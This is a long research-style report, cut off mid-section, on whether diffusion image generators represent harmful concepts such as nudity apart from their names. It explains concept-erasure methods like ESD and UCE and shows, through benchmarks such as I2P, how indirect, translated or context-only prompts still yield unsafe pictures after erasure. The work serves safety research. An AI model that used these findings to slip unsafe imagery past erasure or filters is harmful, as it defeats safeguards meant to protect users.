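# Do image generators represent a harmful visual concept apart from the words that name it?

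## How a prompt becomes a picture, and what representing a concept would mean

Text-to-image models turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most of the models researchers study are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. Developers train them on huge collections of captioned pictures from the web. Those collections contain nudity and gore as well as ordinary subjects such as churches and horses, so the models can generate all of these.

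Developers who want to prevent some of these pictures can screen prompts, screen finished pictures, or alter the model. Methods that alter the model usually take a name, such as "nudity", and break the link between that name and the pictures it produces. If the model can produce a picture only through its name, breaking the link effectively removes the picture. But a model might also hold the visual content in a form that many other phrases can trigger, or that needs no phrase at all, in which case the content remains after the link is broken.

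"Hold the visual content" is vague as it stands. Making it precise takes some acquaintance with how the models work.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022, uses the design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Given the prompt "a photo of a church", its text encoder, CLIP, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into vectors. These vectors are the text embedding, written c below. CLIP learned its vectors by matching captions to pictures, so even the text side of Stable Diffusion carries some information about how churches look.

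The picture starts as a grid of random numbers called the latent, a compressed version of the picture that stays noisy until the last step. A network called the denoiser, in this model a U-Net, receives the latent and the text embedding and predicts the noise. A sampling program subtracts part of the predicted noise and feeds the result back into the denoiser, often for 50 steps. A decoder then expands the clean latent into pixels.

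To train the denoiser, the developers compress a captioned picture into a clean latent z, draw random noise ε and a time step t, and mix the two into a noisy latent z_t. The higher t is, the less of the picture survives. The denoiser, written ε_θ with θ for its weights, has to recover the noise, and training minimises

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

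This is the squared distance between the true noise and the predicted noise, averaged (the symbol 𝔼) over pictures, captions, noise draws and time steps. The loss does not favour the caption over other sources of information. When z_t is almost pure noise, the word "church" is the best clue available, but once a steeple is visible in the latent, the latent provides much the same information.

The text enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, in which each part of the picture draws information from the text embedding:

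$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K=W_K\,c,\qquad V=W_V\,c$$

$$\text{output}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here φ(z_t) stands for the picture's activations at that layer, the numbers the layer works with while the model runs, with one vector for each position in the grid. The model learned the three W matrices in training. Multiplying the queries Q by the keys K gives a score for each pair of position and token. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key vector, keeps the scores moderate, and the softmax turns them into weights that add up to one at each position. Each position then receives a weighted average of the value vectors V. A position where a steeple is forming might give most of its weight to the token "church".

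Keys and values depend only on the prompt and stay the same at every step, while queries come from the picture. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* that the cross-attention output therefore changes with the latent, the time step and the layer, even though the text embedding stays fixed.

The U-Net also has layers that do not take in the text directly, such as self-attention layers, in which positions in the picture draw on one another. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, made heatmaps of cross-attention and self-attention while Stable Diffusion drew two similar pictures of a car, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Cross-attention's contribution depended on whether the prompt contained the word, while self-attention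 contributed to the car's features in both pictures. The heatmaps cover only two pictures and one block of the network, so they are an illustration, rather than a measurement, of how a model might represent a concept apart from the word that names it.

One more ingredient is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced to trade variety for quality. At each step the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, written ∅. The sampling program then exaggerates the difference:

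$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

With s = 1, this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values, such as 7.5, push the picture further towards whatever the prompt adds. The difference in brackets is therefore a working definition of what the prompt contributes at a given step. When Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues amplified this difference tenfold and ran it through the decoder, the pictures showed patterns of the style or object that the prompt named.

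Guidance requires a denoiser that has also been trained on empty prompts, so Ho and Salimans delete the condition from a random share of the training examples. The denoiser must therefore clean up some images of churches from the latent alone, without a caption. A model trained this way has to acquire some information about churches that does not pass through the word "church". The training method does not determine the form of that information. It could be one pattern that stands for churches, or separate pieces of knowledge about stone, arches and pointed roofs that are never combined in one place.

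### Newer models mix text and picture

In FLUX, a family of models from Black Forest Labs, the denoiser is a transformer instead of a U-Net. Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, reconstructed the design of FLUX.1 from its source code because the company had published no technical account of it. FLUX.1 has two text encoders. T5, which was trained only on text, supplies a vector for each token, and CLIP supplies one vector for the whole prompt. The transformer divides the latent into image tokens and joins them with the text tokens in one sequence, where every token can draw on every other. *FreeFlux* (2025) counts 57 transformer blocks in the 12-billion-parameter version, of which 19 use separate weights for text and image tokens and 38 use the same weights for both.

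The denoiser in FLUX.1 predicts a velocity, the straight line from the noise to the clean latent, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts the noise. Both use a squared-distance loss, and the different target matters little to the question of concepts. FLUX's joint attention matters more. In a U-Net, the picture cannot alter the text embedding, but in FLUX the vectors at the text positions take in information from the picture at every block. The CLIP vector also adjusts the blocks without going through attention. An experimenter can therefore separate the words from everything else much less cleanly in FLUX.

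### Two ways to erase a concept

Concept erasure, also called concept unlearning, means changing a trained model so that it stops producing a chosen concept. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, distinguish it from the older sense of machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training examples. They also note that erasure depends on the assumption that concepts are at least partly separate from one another inside the model. Researchers who develop erasure methods mostly take this assumption about representation for granted.

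There are two basic forms. One changes the noise that the model predicts. In Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the model with the original weights θ* and train a second copy so that

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

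The right-hand side is the guidance formula with the strength s replaced by −η, so the edited model learns to respond to "church" as the original would if guidance pushed it away from churches. Training takes 1,000 steps. It needs no pictures because the model generates its own half-finished examples from the prompt.

ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and its effect is mostly limited to prompts that name the erased concept. After it erases "Van Gogh", prompts that name him no longer produce his style, and other painters' styles survive. ESD-u trains all the other layers and also strips Van Gogh-like features from other painters' styles. This is a drawback for erasing an artist's style, but Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues argue that it suits nudity, which should be removed even when the prompt does not mention it. On 4,703 test prompts, Stable Diffusion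 1.4 produced 796 pictures in which a detector found exposed body parts, and ESD-u cut this to 134.

Results for ordinary objects were uneven. Across ten object classes, the average share of pictures that a classifier recognised as the erased object fell from 78.2 to 12.6 percent. The share fell from 99.6 to 0.4 percent for "French horn" but only from 73.8 to 54.2 percent for "church". Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues saw that in some pictures erasure had removed the crosses from the churches but not the buildings themselves.

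The other basic form edits weights directly, with no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, start from the matrices W_K and W_V, through which all text must pass on its way into the U-Net's cross-attention. Their method, UCE, looks for a new matrix W that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W^{\text{old}}c_i^{*}\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

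E is the list of text embeddings for the concepts to erase, and P is the list for the concepts to preserve. For each erased concept c_i, the editor chooses a substitute c_i*, such as the embedding of "art" for an artist's name or of the empty prompt for "nudity". The first sum makes the erased word produce the keys and values of its substitute, and the second keeps the keys and values of the preserved words as they were. The problem has an exact solution, which a computer finds in under a minute.

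The solution also shows precisely what such an edit reaches. Suppose the list E contains only "church", with embedding c and substitute c*. Let C be the sum of the products $c_k c_k^{\top}$ over all the listed embeddings, erased and preserved, and assume that C has an inverse. Then for any input x,

$$Wx=W^{\text{old}}x+\left(c^{\top}C^{-1}x\right)W^{\text{old}}(c^{*}-c)$$

The factor in round brackets before the last term is a single number that measures how closely x resembles the embedding of "church". The layer swaps in the substitute if this number is near one and behaves as before if it is zero. The formula contains nothing about what churches look like. An indirect prompt, meaning an ordinary prompt that mentions things that usually accompany the concept but leaves out its name, could score close to zero and still lead to a picture with a church in it.

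ESD also identifies its target by a text embedding, c. The method reverses the difference that c defines, and it trains with c as the prompt. ESD-u has wider effects, because every prompt uses the layers it alters, but the change is still defined by what the frozen model associated with c. *Unlearn in Context* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2026) calls both families keyword-based. This report uses the term word-targeted erasure for erasure that identifies the concept by its name or by a few prompts.

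Pham and colleagues also tested how much a text embedding can change before the model stops drawing the concept. They added random noise to the embedding of "a photo of church" and had an unedited Stable Diffusion model draw the result. A classifier's top guess was "church" for 86 percent of pictures with no noise added, 75 percent at a noise ratio of 0.3, 38 percent at 0.5 and 1 percent at 0.8. The prompt's embedding is therefore one point in a region that yields churches, and an edit that targets that point may miss part of the region. However, this finding concerns the text input, and a model with no representation of churches beyond what it derives from text could produce the same result.

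### Four tests

Researchers in this field look for one or more of four kinds of evidence that a model represents a church apart from the words for it. A model can show one kind without showing the others.

To test whether the concept can be read from activations, researchers collect activations while the model draws pictures with and without churches. They train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict "church" or "no church" from these activations, then try it on new pictures. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it or where it came from. It may have come from the text, since cross-attention copies material from the text embedding into the activations at every step.

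Another test is whether changing the activations changes the picture. Researchers usually find a direction (a line in the space of activations) or a subspace (a span of several lines) that goes with the concept, then add it or remove it. If v is a direction of length one and h is an activation vector, replacing h with h − (h·v)v removes the part of h that lies along v. If the church vanishes and the meadow around it stays, the direction plays a causal part in drawing churches. It is essential to compare the result with changes of the same size in random directions, because a large enough disturbance will ruin any picture and could remove the church that way.

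The prompts "a photo of a church" and "villagers gather under the steeple for a wedding" share few words. If both produce the same activation pattern in the denoiser, and prompts about garages do not, the pattern follows the content more than the phrasing. The pattern may be a direction, a subspace, or a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Text encoders already place related phrases near one another, so this test is informative only if the denoiser groups the prompts better than the text embedding does.

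One test is whether the model can produce the concept without text. With an empty prompt, the text embedding contains no information about churches. If churches appear anyway, or if the denoiser completes one from a faint outline in the latent, the word was not necessary. When an outline is used, though, part of the church came from outside the model, and the experimenter has to work out how much.

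Suppose someone trains a probe to distinguish pictures generated from "a photo of a church" from pictures generated from "a photo of a garage". The probe classifies 99 percent of new pictures from these prompts correctly, so the model passes the reading test. But when the wedding prompt produces a picture with a church in the background, the probe classifies it as "no church". The model has failed the test of shared patterns, at least for the pattern this probe found. The example is invented, but the mechanism comes from the cross-attention formula. The output of cross-attention is an average of value vectors, and the value vector of the token "church" was in every positive training example, so the probe learned to detect the token. The probe's direction might even pass the test of intervention on pictures whose prompts name a church, because subtracting it would cancel the word's contribution.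 Anyone who looked only at those prompts would wrongly conclude that they had found the model's concept of a church, and a defence built on it could fail when a prompt produces a church without naming one.

It therefore matters which tests an experiment runs. Word-targeted erasure can be adequate even if a model passes the reading test, but it is likely to be inadequate if the model passes the last two. A representation-level defence, which reads or changes activations inside the generator instead of filtering words, needs a pattern that differently worded prompts share. To alter the picture, it also needs that pattern to have a causal effect.

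### Who decides that a picture is harmful

Harmful content is harder to recognise than a church, and in most of these studies the researchers use software or a list to decide what counts. Xie and colleagues describe the usual category, "not safe for work", as content unsuitable for general audiences, and list nudity, graphic violence and hate symbols. These have little in common visually, so a model could plausibly represent each of them without representing the category as a whole.

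Researchers use different detectors for different categories. Moon and colleagues use NudeNet, a nudity detector, for unsafe pictures, a separate recogniser for celebrities, and a general vision-language model for artistic styles and cartoon characters. A model therefore counts as no longer producing nudity when NudeNet stops detecting it in the model's pictures. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues noticed that NudeNet gave too many false positives for one type of body part, so they had to check those pictures by hand.

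Whether a model appears able to draw something also depends on how strictly one reads the detector. When Pham and colleagues had the unedited model draw a cassette player, "cassette player" was the classifier's top guess for 5 percent of the pictures and among its top five guesses for 97 percent. Probes also depend on the detector, because a probe trained on a detector's labels learns the detector's boundary, including its mistakes.

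### Why the experiments use old models

Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, which are several generations behind current models. Researchers still use them partly out of habit, or to keep results comparable with earlier work. The erasure methods ESD and UCE date from 2023, and papers from late 2026, such as *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), still use both as baselines.

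The methods also suit the older architecture. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) reports that ESD could not work on Stable Diffusion 3 because its sampling procedure differs. That obstacle no longer holds, since *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of the ESD loss for models that predict velocities. Model size is also now a weak reason to keep using the older architecture. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced an open model with 5.6 billion parameters that runs on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

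The training data is a better reason to study the older models. Stable Diffusion 1.x learned from a large web collection that still included explicit pictures, so it has explicit content for researchers to look for and erase. According to the model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev*, the company filtered unsafe pictures out of the training data and then fine-tuned the model several times to suppress certain concepts. If a probe finds no trace of nudity in such a model, the filter may have kept the content out or the fine-tuning may have hidden it, and the probe's result doesn't show which. Experiments on the older models are easier to interpret. But those models take in a fixed text embedding through one kind of layer, which FLUX does not, so a result that depends on this feature may not carry over to the models people now use.

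## Unsafe pictures from prompts that name nothing unsafe

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues tested ESD on 4,703 prompts from a collection called I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts". Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) assembled it for *Safe Latent Diffusion* to test their own defence, which steers a picture away from unsafe content while it forms. I2P later became a standard test for erasure methods.

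### Prompts chosen for their pictures

Schramowski and colleagues collected the prompts in I2P from Lexica, a searchable gallery of pictures that people had made with Stable Diffusion. They searched it for 26 keywords and phrases covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each one, they took the prompts of up to 250 top results, and then they removed duplicates. Lexica uses CLIP to compare the search term with the pictures rather than their prompts, so a prompt is in I2P because the picture made from it matched a term such as "violence", regardless of the prompt's wording.

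Perspective, a classifier that scores text for toxicity, flagged only 1.5 percent of the prompts. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten pictures for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran two detectors on them. They used NudeNet to detect exposed genitals and Q16, which was trained on images that people in the United States had rated from "immoral" to "moral", to detect other unsafe content. At least one detector flagged 39 percent of the pictures. The share ranged from 34 percent for harassment and illegal activity to 52 percent for shocking images. A prompt's toxicity score only weakly predicted whether its pictures would be flagged.

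Q16 also flags some harmless pictures, and Schramowski and colleagues put its false positive rate at roughly 9 percent. A toxicity score measures how abusive a text is, so a calm description of a wound can pass. Some I2P prompts clearly imply unsafe content and others do not mention it at all, so the 98.5 percent that passed are not all innocent requests. The researchers selected prompts based on their pictures, so the 39 percent does not estimate how often an ordinary user would come across unsafe content.

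The prompt still matters a great deal. Schramowski and colleagues estimated that if a user tries 25 prompts from I2P, the worst of them will give unsafe pictures about 96 percent of the time. If every prompt had the same 39 percent risk, and each were used to make ten pictures, the worst of the 25 would give only about seven unsafe pictures out of ten. So some prompts lead to unsafe pictures almost every time and others much less often. Something in the riskier prompts steers the model toward unsafe pictures, and the toxicity score mostly doesn't detect it.

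Even an innocuous word such as a nationality can steer a generator toward nudity. Schramowski and colleagues prompted a model with a nationality followed by a neutral noun, generating 100 pictures for each of 50 countries. NudeNet detected nudity in 35 percent of the pictures on average, but in more than 75 percent of those for Japan. The researchers then looked up the 100 training pictures that CLIP placed nearest to each phrase. On average, 22 percent of these were explicit, compared with 90 percent for Japan. They attribute the result to the sexualised portrayal of Asian women on the English-language web, which the model learned in training.

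### Ten thousand descriptions of one thing

The wording of prompts in I2P varied without control, but *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) varied it deliberately. It covers 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon or game characters, and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing images). For each concept, a language model listed about 15 attributes, then wrote some 10,000 prompts that combined one to three of them. The researchers ran these prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without seven unlearning methods. They also translated 1,000 prompts per concept into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese.

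The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a detector found the concept, for the unedited model and four of the methods. Receler trains a small add-on network with the same objective as ESD. MACE uses attention maps to find the part of the picture that belongs to the concept.

| Method | Celebrities | Characters | Unsafe content | Unsafe content, translated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
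| None | 62.8 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 32.2 |
| ESD | 8.5 | 4.7 | 34.3 | 15.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 3.4 | 60.3 | 24.8 |
| Receler | 0.8 | 2.6 | 27.2 | 8.5 |
| MACE | 0.2 | 5.0 | 34.4 | 35.4 |

Every method did far worse at removing unsafe content than at removing celebrities and characters. UCE removed almost all the celebrities, but the rate for nudity alone fell only from 51.5 to 51.4 percent. This may be because UCE's exact solution changes only the inputs that resemble the erased words. A prompt about a cartoon character normally contains the character's name, so it closely resembles them. But the sample prompts for violence describe scenes of war or crime without naming the category, so an edit aimed at a few words would have little effect on them. Moon, Lee and colleagues also suspect that unsafe content is hard to remove because so many different keywords go with it.

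Some of the difference may have more ordinary causes. The researchers made a separate model for each celebrity, style or character, but had a single model unlearn all three kinds of unsafe content at once, which is a harder task. A missing name also can't be the whole explanation, because UCE cut artists' styles only from 64 to 36 percent even though the prompts were supposed to evoke the artist clearly, for example by name. The detector is another problem, because Moon, Lee and colleagues used Q16 for unsafe content, and it does poorly on nudity. Schramowski and colleagues had added NudeNet for that reason.

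Many of these prompts describe violence or nudity openly and omit only the name of the category. Results from them show that an edit aimed at a few words misses other words for the same thing, which is a weaker finding than unsafe pictures from innocent text. I2P comes closer to testing innocent text, and on its prompts the unedited model produced unsafe pictures 34 percent of the time and the UCE model 36 percent. But I2P is also milder. Moon, Lee and colleagues point out that NudeNet gives only 2.8 percent of its pictures a probability of nudity above one half, so most of what the detectors flag in I2P is something other than nudity.

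Translating a prompt changes nearly all its words but keeps its meaning. The unedited model produced about half as many unsafe pictures from translated prompts as from English ones. These figures are approximate, because the separate results for the three unsafe categories average 38 percent, while the overall results give 32 percent. ESD, which the researchers applied with English words, removed about half of the unsafe pictures for both English and translated prompts, so it must have acted on something the two have in common. MACE roughly halved the rate for English prompts and made little or no difference for translated ones.

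However, the languages may have something in common other than a visual concept. CLIP may place a Spanish phrase near its English equivalent, and some words barely differ between languages. "Violence", for example, is almost the same word in four of the five.

Some of the celebrity results also point to the text side. Ablating Concepts trains the model to treat a name as a more general phrase, such as "middle aged woman". With English prompts, it cut pictures of Taylor Swift to 2 percent and pictures of Tom Cruise to under 1 percent. With translated prompts, the rates were 44 and 38 percent, while the other eight celebrities stayed below 10 percent. Translation keeps a celebrity's name but changes the words around it. CLIP's vector for a token depends on the words that come before it, so an edit can apparently miss a prompt that contains the name it was meant to erase.

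### When the harm lies in the combination

Sometimes each part of a prompt is safe however it is worded, and the harm arises only when two things appear together. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents 51 pairs of ordinary subjects that are acceptable separately but together suggest, for instance, bigotry, drug use or self-harm. The collection has about 20,000 prompts, including prompts for each subject alone, and the researchers tested 13 models. They counted a picture as harmful only if both subjects appeared in it and an automatic evaluator judged it unsafe.

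Newer models produced the harmful result more often. Stable Diffusion 1.4 avoided it in 59 percent of pictures and FLUX.1 in fewer than 2 percent. Most of this difference arose because Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both subjects in only 49 percent of its pictures, against 99 percent for FLUX.1. Among the pictures with both subjects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 avoided the harm in 15 percent and FLUX.1 in 1 percent.

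The figure for FLUX.1 overstates its competence, because Zhang and colleagues used that model to screen the prompts and kept only those from which it drew the right subjects. The trend also holds without FLUX.1. SDXL drew both subjects in 77 percent of pictures and Stable Diffusion 3.5 in 93 percent, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced correspondingly more harmful results. A bigger worry is that the researchers trained the evaluator on the same 51 pairs, so it is likely to rate a picture "unsafe" whenever both subjects are present. Its ratings correlated well with human ratings on these pairs (0.83) but only moderately on a separate set of combinations that were not in its training data (0.49).

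For many of the pairs, the harm is probably not a single concept. To draw one of these pairs, a model needs to be able to draw each subject and to put things into the same scene. The harm comes from what viewers know about history, religion or crime, and the model can produce it without representing any of that. So many pictures show cakes with candles that a model may well have learned "birthday" as a unit with its own typical look. Few pictures show a cake beside a spanner, so the model presumably assembles that scene from parts. Some of the 51 pairs may be learned as units and others assembled from parts, but it is hard to think of a visual feature that all 51 share.

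Zhang and colleagues looked for a representation of the harm and found only representations of the separate subjects. In FLUX.1, attention maps picked out each of the two subjects but showed no separate pattern for their combined meaning. When the researchers ran the finished pictures through CLIP, pictures of the combinations landed near or between pictures of the separate subjects and formed no distinct unsafe cluster. These results fit the idea that the model only assembles the parts, but they're weak evidence for it. An attention map shows where individual words have their effect, so it may not reveal a relation between two subjects. CLIP is a separate model, so its image embeddings don't show what FLUX.1 computes.

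Zhang and colleagues got more mixed results with detectors. They trained two existing detectors of unsafe pictures on half of their data. When the same pairs appeared in training and testing, the detectors caught 91 and 85 percent of the harmful pictures. When the test pairs were new, they caught 68 and 70 percent, still far above the 21 and 25 percent they caught before training. Either some of what they learned carries over to new pairs, or training made them more likely to flag any picture. For the first detector, the published scores imply that about half of the pictures it flagged in new pairs were harmless.

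On SDXL and ten of the pairs, the unedited model avoided the harmful result in 23 percent of pictures, and the best of nine concept erasure methods raised this to 45 percent. All nine made the model worse at drawing unrelated subjects. These failures are weak evidence about whether a model represents nudity apart from the word, because in these cases there may be no single representation to find or remove.

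### Three explanations for the same pictures

Nudity and gore are better candidates because each has a recognisable look. Many phrases produce images of them, possibly because those phrases all activate the same visual representation in the denoiser, but two other explanations also fit.

One explanation is that the text encoder places the phrases close together, so the denoiser would receive similar input each time and would need no concept of its own to unite them. The UCE results count against the simplest version of this explanation. If CLIP gave every violent scene nearly the same embedding as the word "violence", an edit that redirected the word would have redirected the scenes as well. But the phrases could still lie close enough together to produce the same kind of picture while being too far from the erased word for the edit to affect them, as Pham and colleagues' experiment with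 noisy embeddings suggested.

The way Schramowski and colleagues gathered I2P may even favour prompts of this kind. They searched Lexica, which returned pictures whose CLIP embeddings were close to the search term's. A picture's embedding is usually close to its prompt's too, so prompts with embeddings close to the search term's were more likely to be included.

The remaining explanation is that captions in the training data left out what the pictures showed. If many nude pictures have captions that mention only a nationality, a painter or a mood, the model can learn to draw nudity from each of these words separately. It would then have many separate associations but no common representation of nudity. The nationality experiment looks like a case of this. But Schramowski and colleagues selected the training pictures that CLIP placed nearest to the phrase. The 90 percent figure for Japan therefore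 reflects CLIP's associations as well as the contents of the training data, and it fits both explanations.

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered sexual pictures out of the denoiser's training data, but the text encoder was trained on unfiltered data. In the nationality experiment, nudity fell from 36 percent with version 1.4 to 12 percent with version 2.0. This suggests that an association in the text encoder is not enough and that the denoiser's training pictures matter too. However, version 2.0 also uses a different text encoder, which could explain some of the drop. Filtering also didn't help much on I2P, where the rate for the sexual category fell only from 35 to 29 percent and the overall rate stayed at about 40 percent.

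More than one of these explanations could be true. Careless captions, for example, could be why CLIP, the denoiser or both came to group certain phrases. But the explanations predict different things about the inside of the model, and I2P and the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark can't test those predictions because they record only prompts and finished pictures.

Suppose one set of prompts produces churches by mentioning weddings and another by mentioning bell-ringing, and neither contains the word "church". If the link between the two sets comes from the text encoder, the denoiser's activations should group them no better than the text embedding does. To test whether the model uses one representation of churches for both sets or a separate association for each, an experimenter can find the activation pattern that goes with churches in the wedding pictures and remove it while the model generates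 pictures from the bell-ringing prompts. The churches should disappear if the representation is shared, and most should remain if the associations are separate.

Once a steeple is visible in the latent, the denoiser processes the same shapes whichever words led to them, so the activations could end up similar even if the model had learned a separate association for each wording. In such an experiment, a difference between the explanations is therefore most likely to show in the early denoising steps.

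An experimenter could also remove the text from the comparison by keeping the prompt fixed. A prompt about a wedding might produce a church from one random starting latent and a garden from another. The text embedding is identical, so any difference in activations must come from the starting latent. The experimenter could then train a probe on the activations from many such pictures and test it on pictures from prompts with quite different words. If it still recognised churches, similar text embeddings or a response tied to one phrase would not easily explain the result. The probe would also have to outperform one trained directly on the noisy latents, since otherwise the information might already be in the half-finished picture, with the denoiser adding nothing.

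## A model that has unlearned "horse" is asked for a jockey

A picture of a jockey at a racetrack nearly always has a horse in it, even if the prompt does not contain the word. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) used prompts that imply an object without naming it to test whether an edited model had lost the object or only its name. They erased "horse", "dog", "cat", "bear" and "castle" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, with thirteen methods. Then they checked whether these prompts still produced the object, and whether the model could still draw similar things, such as donkeys.

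### Four families of prompts

Direct prompts name the target, and indirect prompts mention only things that usually accompany it. Neighbour prompts name similar concepts, which for "horse" were pony, mare, stallion, foal, donkey, mule and zebra. Control prompts name unrelated things, such as a cactus or a jellyfish. For each target, the researchers generated 100 pictures from direct prompts, 100 to 235 from indirect prompts, and 50 for each neighbour and control. They then used CLIP to assign each picture the best match from 65 labels.

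Wang and colleagues drew the context words for the indirect prompts from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web pictures of the kind Stable Diffusion learned from. They extracted words and short phrases from captions that mention a horse, dropped function words and anything that names a horse, and ranked the rest by how strongly they were associated with "horse" in the captions. The list for "horse" included "jockey", "saddle", "racetrack" and "polo", and the list for "castle" included "moat", "turret" and "drawbridge". They then combined these words into prompts and threw out any prompt that contained the target's name or a variant of it.

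The prompts therefore use associations the model could have picked up in training. They also hint strongly at a horse, since a reader who sees "jockey" and "saddle" together knows there is one. This makes them an easier test than the innocent-looking prompts in I2P.

### Leakage and damage

The unedited model drew the target in response to 58.7 percent of the indirect prompts on average. The share was 96 percent for cats, 86 for bears, 76 for horses, 27 for dogs and just under 10 for castles. Wang and colleagues call it leakage when the target still appears in response to such prompts after erasure.

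The table compares UCE, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), SAeUron and STEREO. Here, SLD steers generation away from the target instead of from unsafe content. SAeUron switches off features that a sparse autoencoder associates with the target. STEREO first searches for text embeddings that still produce the target after an erasure, then trains the model to suppress the whole subspace that those embeddings span. The last two columns show the share of pictures that CLIP recognised as the intended concept, relative to the unedited model.

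| Method | Target drawn from indirect prompts (%) | Neighbours kept (%) | Controls kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 100 | 100 |
| UCE | 10.5 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SAeUron | 27.6 | 59.0 | 89.2 |
| SLD | 0.5 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
| STEREO | 3.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

SLD and STEREO nearly eliminated the target, including from prompts that name it, but both damaged the model's ability to draw neighbouring concepts, STEREO severely. After STEREO erased "horse", the model kept only 15 percent of its ability to draw the neighbours and 27 percent for the controls, so the damage went well beyond animals that look like horses. Thorough erasure does not require that much damage. With AdvUnlearn, which trains a model against prompts that bring the concept back, the target still appeared in 9 percent of pictures from indirect prompts, but the model kept 72 percent of its ability to draw the neighbours and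 99 percent for the controls.

SAeUron's averages combine very different results. It kept more than 80 percent of the neighbours of "horse" and "cat" but only 4 percent of those of "dog". The averages also leave out "castle", because the method's developers had released no features for it. For the four animals alone, the unedited model's rate for indirect prompts was 71 percent, so SAeUron removed a little over half of the leakage.

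UCE's average is also misleading, although UCE looks like the best compromise in the table. The published standard deviation for its leakage, 23.4, is almost the largest possible for five non-negative numbers with an average of 10.5. One target must have leaked in about half of its indirect pictures and the other four hardly at all. UCE was weaker on direct prompts, which name the target, and still drew the target from 19 percent of them. Wang and colleagues gave it no list of concepts to preserve, so the edit could change other embeddings that resemble the target's. This may be why it affected the indirect prompts, but it makes it harder to explain why the neighbours survived.

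Averaged over the targets, none of the thirteen methods both removed the target from more than 90 percent of direct pictures and kept more than 80 percent of the neighbours. TRUST, which retrains only the neurons most associated with the target, came closest, removing the target from 94 percent of direct pictures and keeping 76 percent of the neighbours.

The ESD result on "horse" is the most telling evidence on whether a model holds a concept apart from its name. The edited model drew a horse for 20 percent of the prompts that asked for one, and for 34 percent of the prompts that mentioned only related things such as jockeys and saddles. The model could still draw horses, and the edit had mainly changed its response to the word.

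ESD still had some effect on the indirect prompts, since the unedited model had drawn horses from 76 percent of them. For bears, the rate fell from 86 to 9 percent, even though the edit used only the word "bear". The link between the word and its usual context may come from the text encoder. When Wang and colleagues plotted the CLIP embeddings of the two kinds of horse prompt, those with only context words lay close to those containing "horse". The remaining leakage could come from one shared representation of horses or from a separate association between jockeys and horses.

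CLIP's labels make some of these figures less reliable. "Labrador" and "beagle" are separate labels, so a picture of a labrador does not count as a dog. Wang and colleagues checked that CLIP could distinguish the five targets from one another, which it did well, but this is much easier than distinguishing a mare from a horse. They also tested five more targets, with only four methods, and the labels may also explain an odd result there. After ESD erased "butterfly", the share of pictures from indirect prompts that CLIP labeled "butterfly" rose from 12 to 29 percent. "Monarch butterfly" was also a label, and perhaps CLIP applied it to many of the original model's pictures but labeled the edited model's less distinct insects "butterfly".

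Leakage can also be low because there was little to remove. Wang and colleagues report that clean erasure is possible for castles and snakes, where three combinations of method and target passed both of their thresholds. In two of the three, erasure hardly changed how often indirect prompts produced the object. With SEOT, which alters the text embedding as the model runs, the rate for castles fell only from 9.5 to 6.5 percent, and with ESD the rate for snakes rose from 6.0 to 6.8 percent. Only AdvUnlearn on "castle" removed the object from the results of both direct and indirect prompts while keeping most neighbouring concepts.

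### How much two concepts overlap

Wang and colleagues explain the trade-off between leakage and damage geometrically. For each prompt p, they take the output of one cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net, halfway through the 50 denoising steps, and average it over the positions in the picture to get one vector, Φ(p). The activation region R_c of a concept c is the set of these vectors for all prompts whose pictures contain c.

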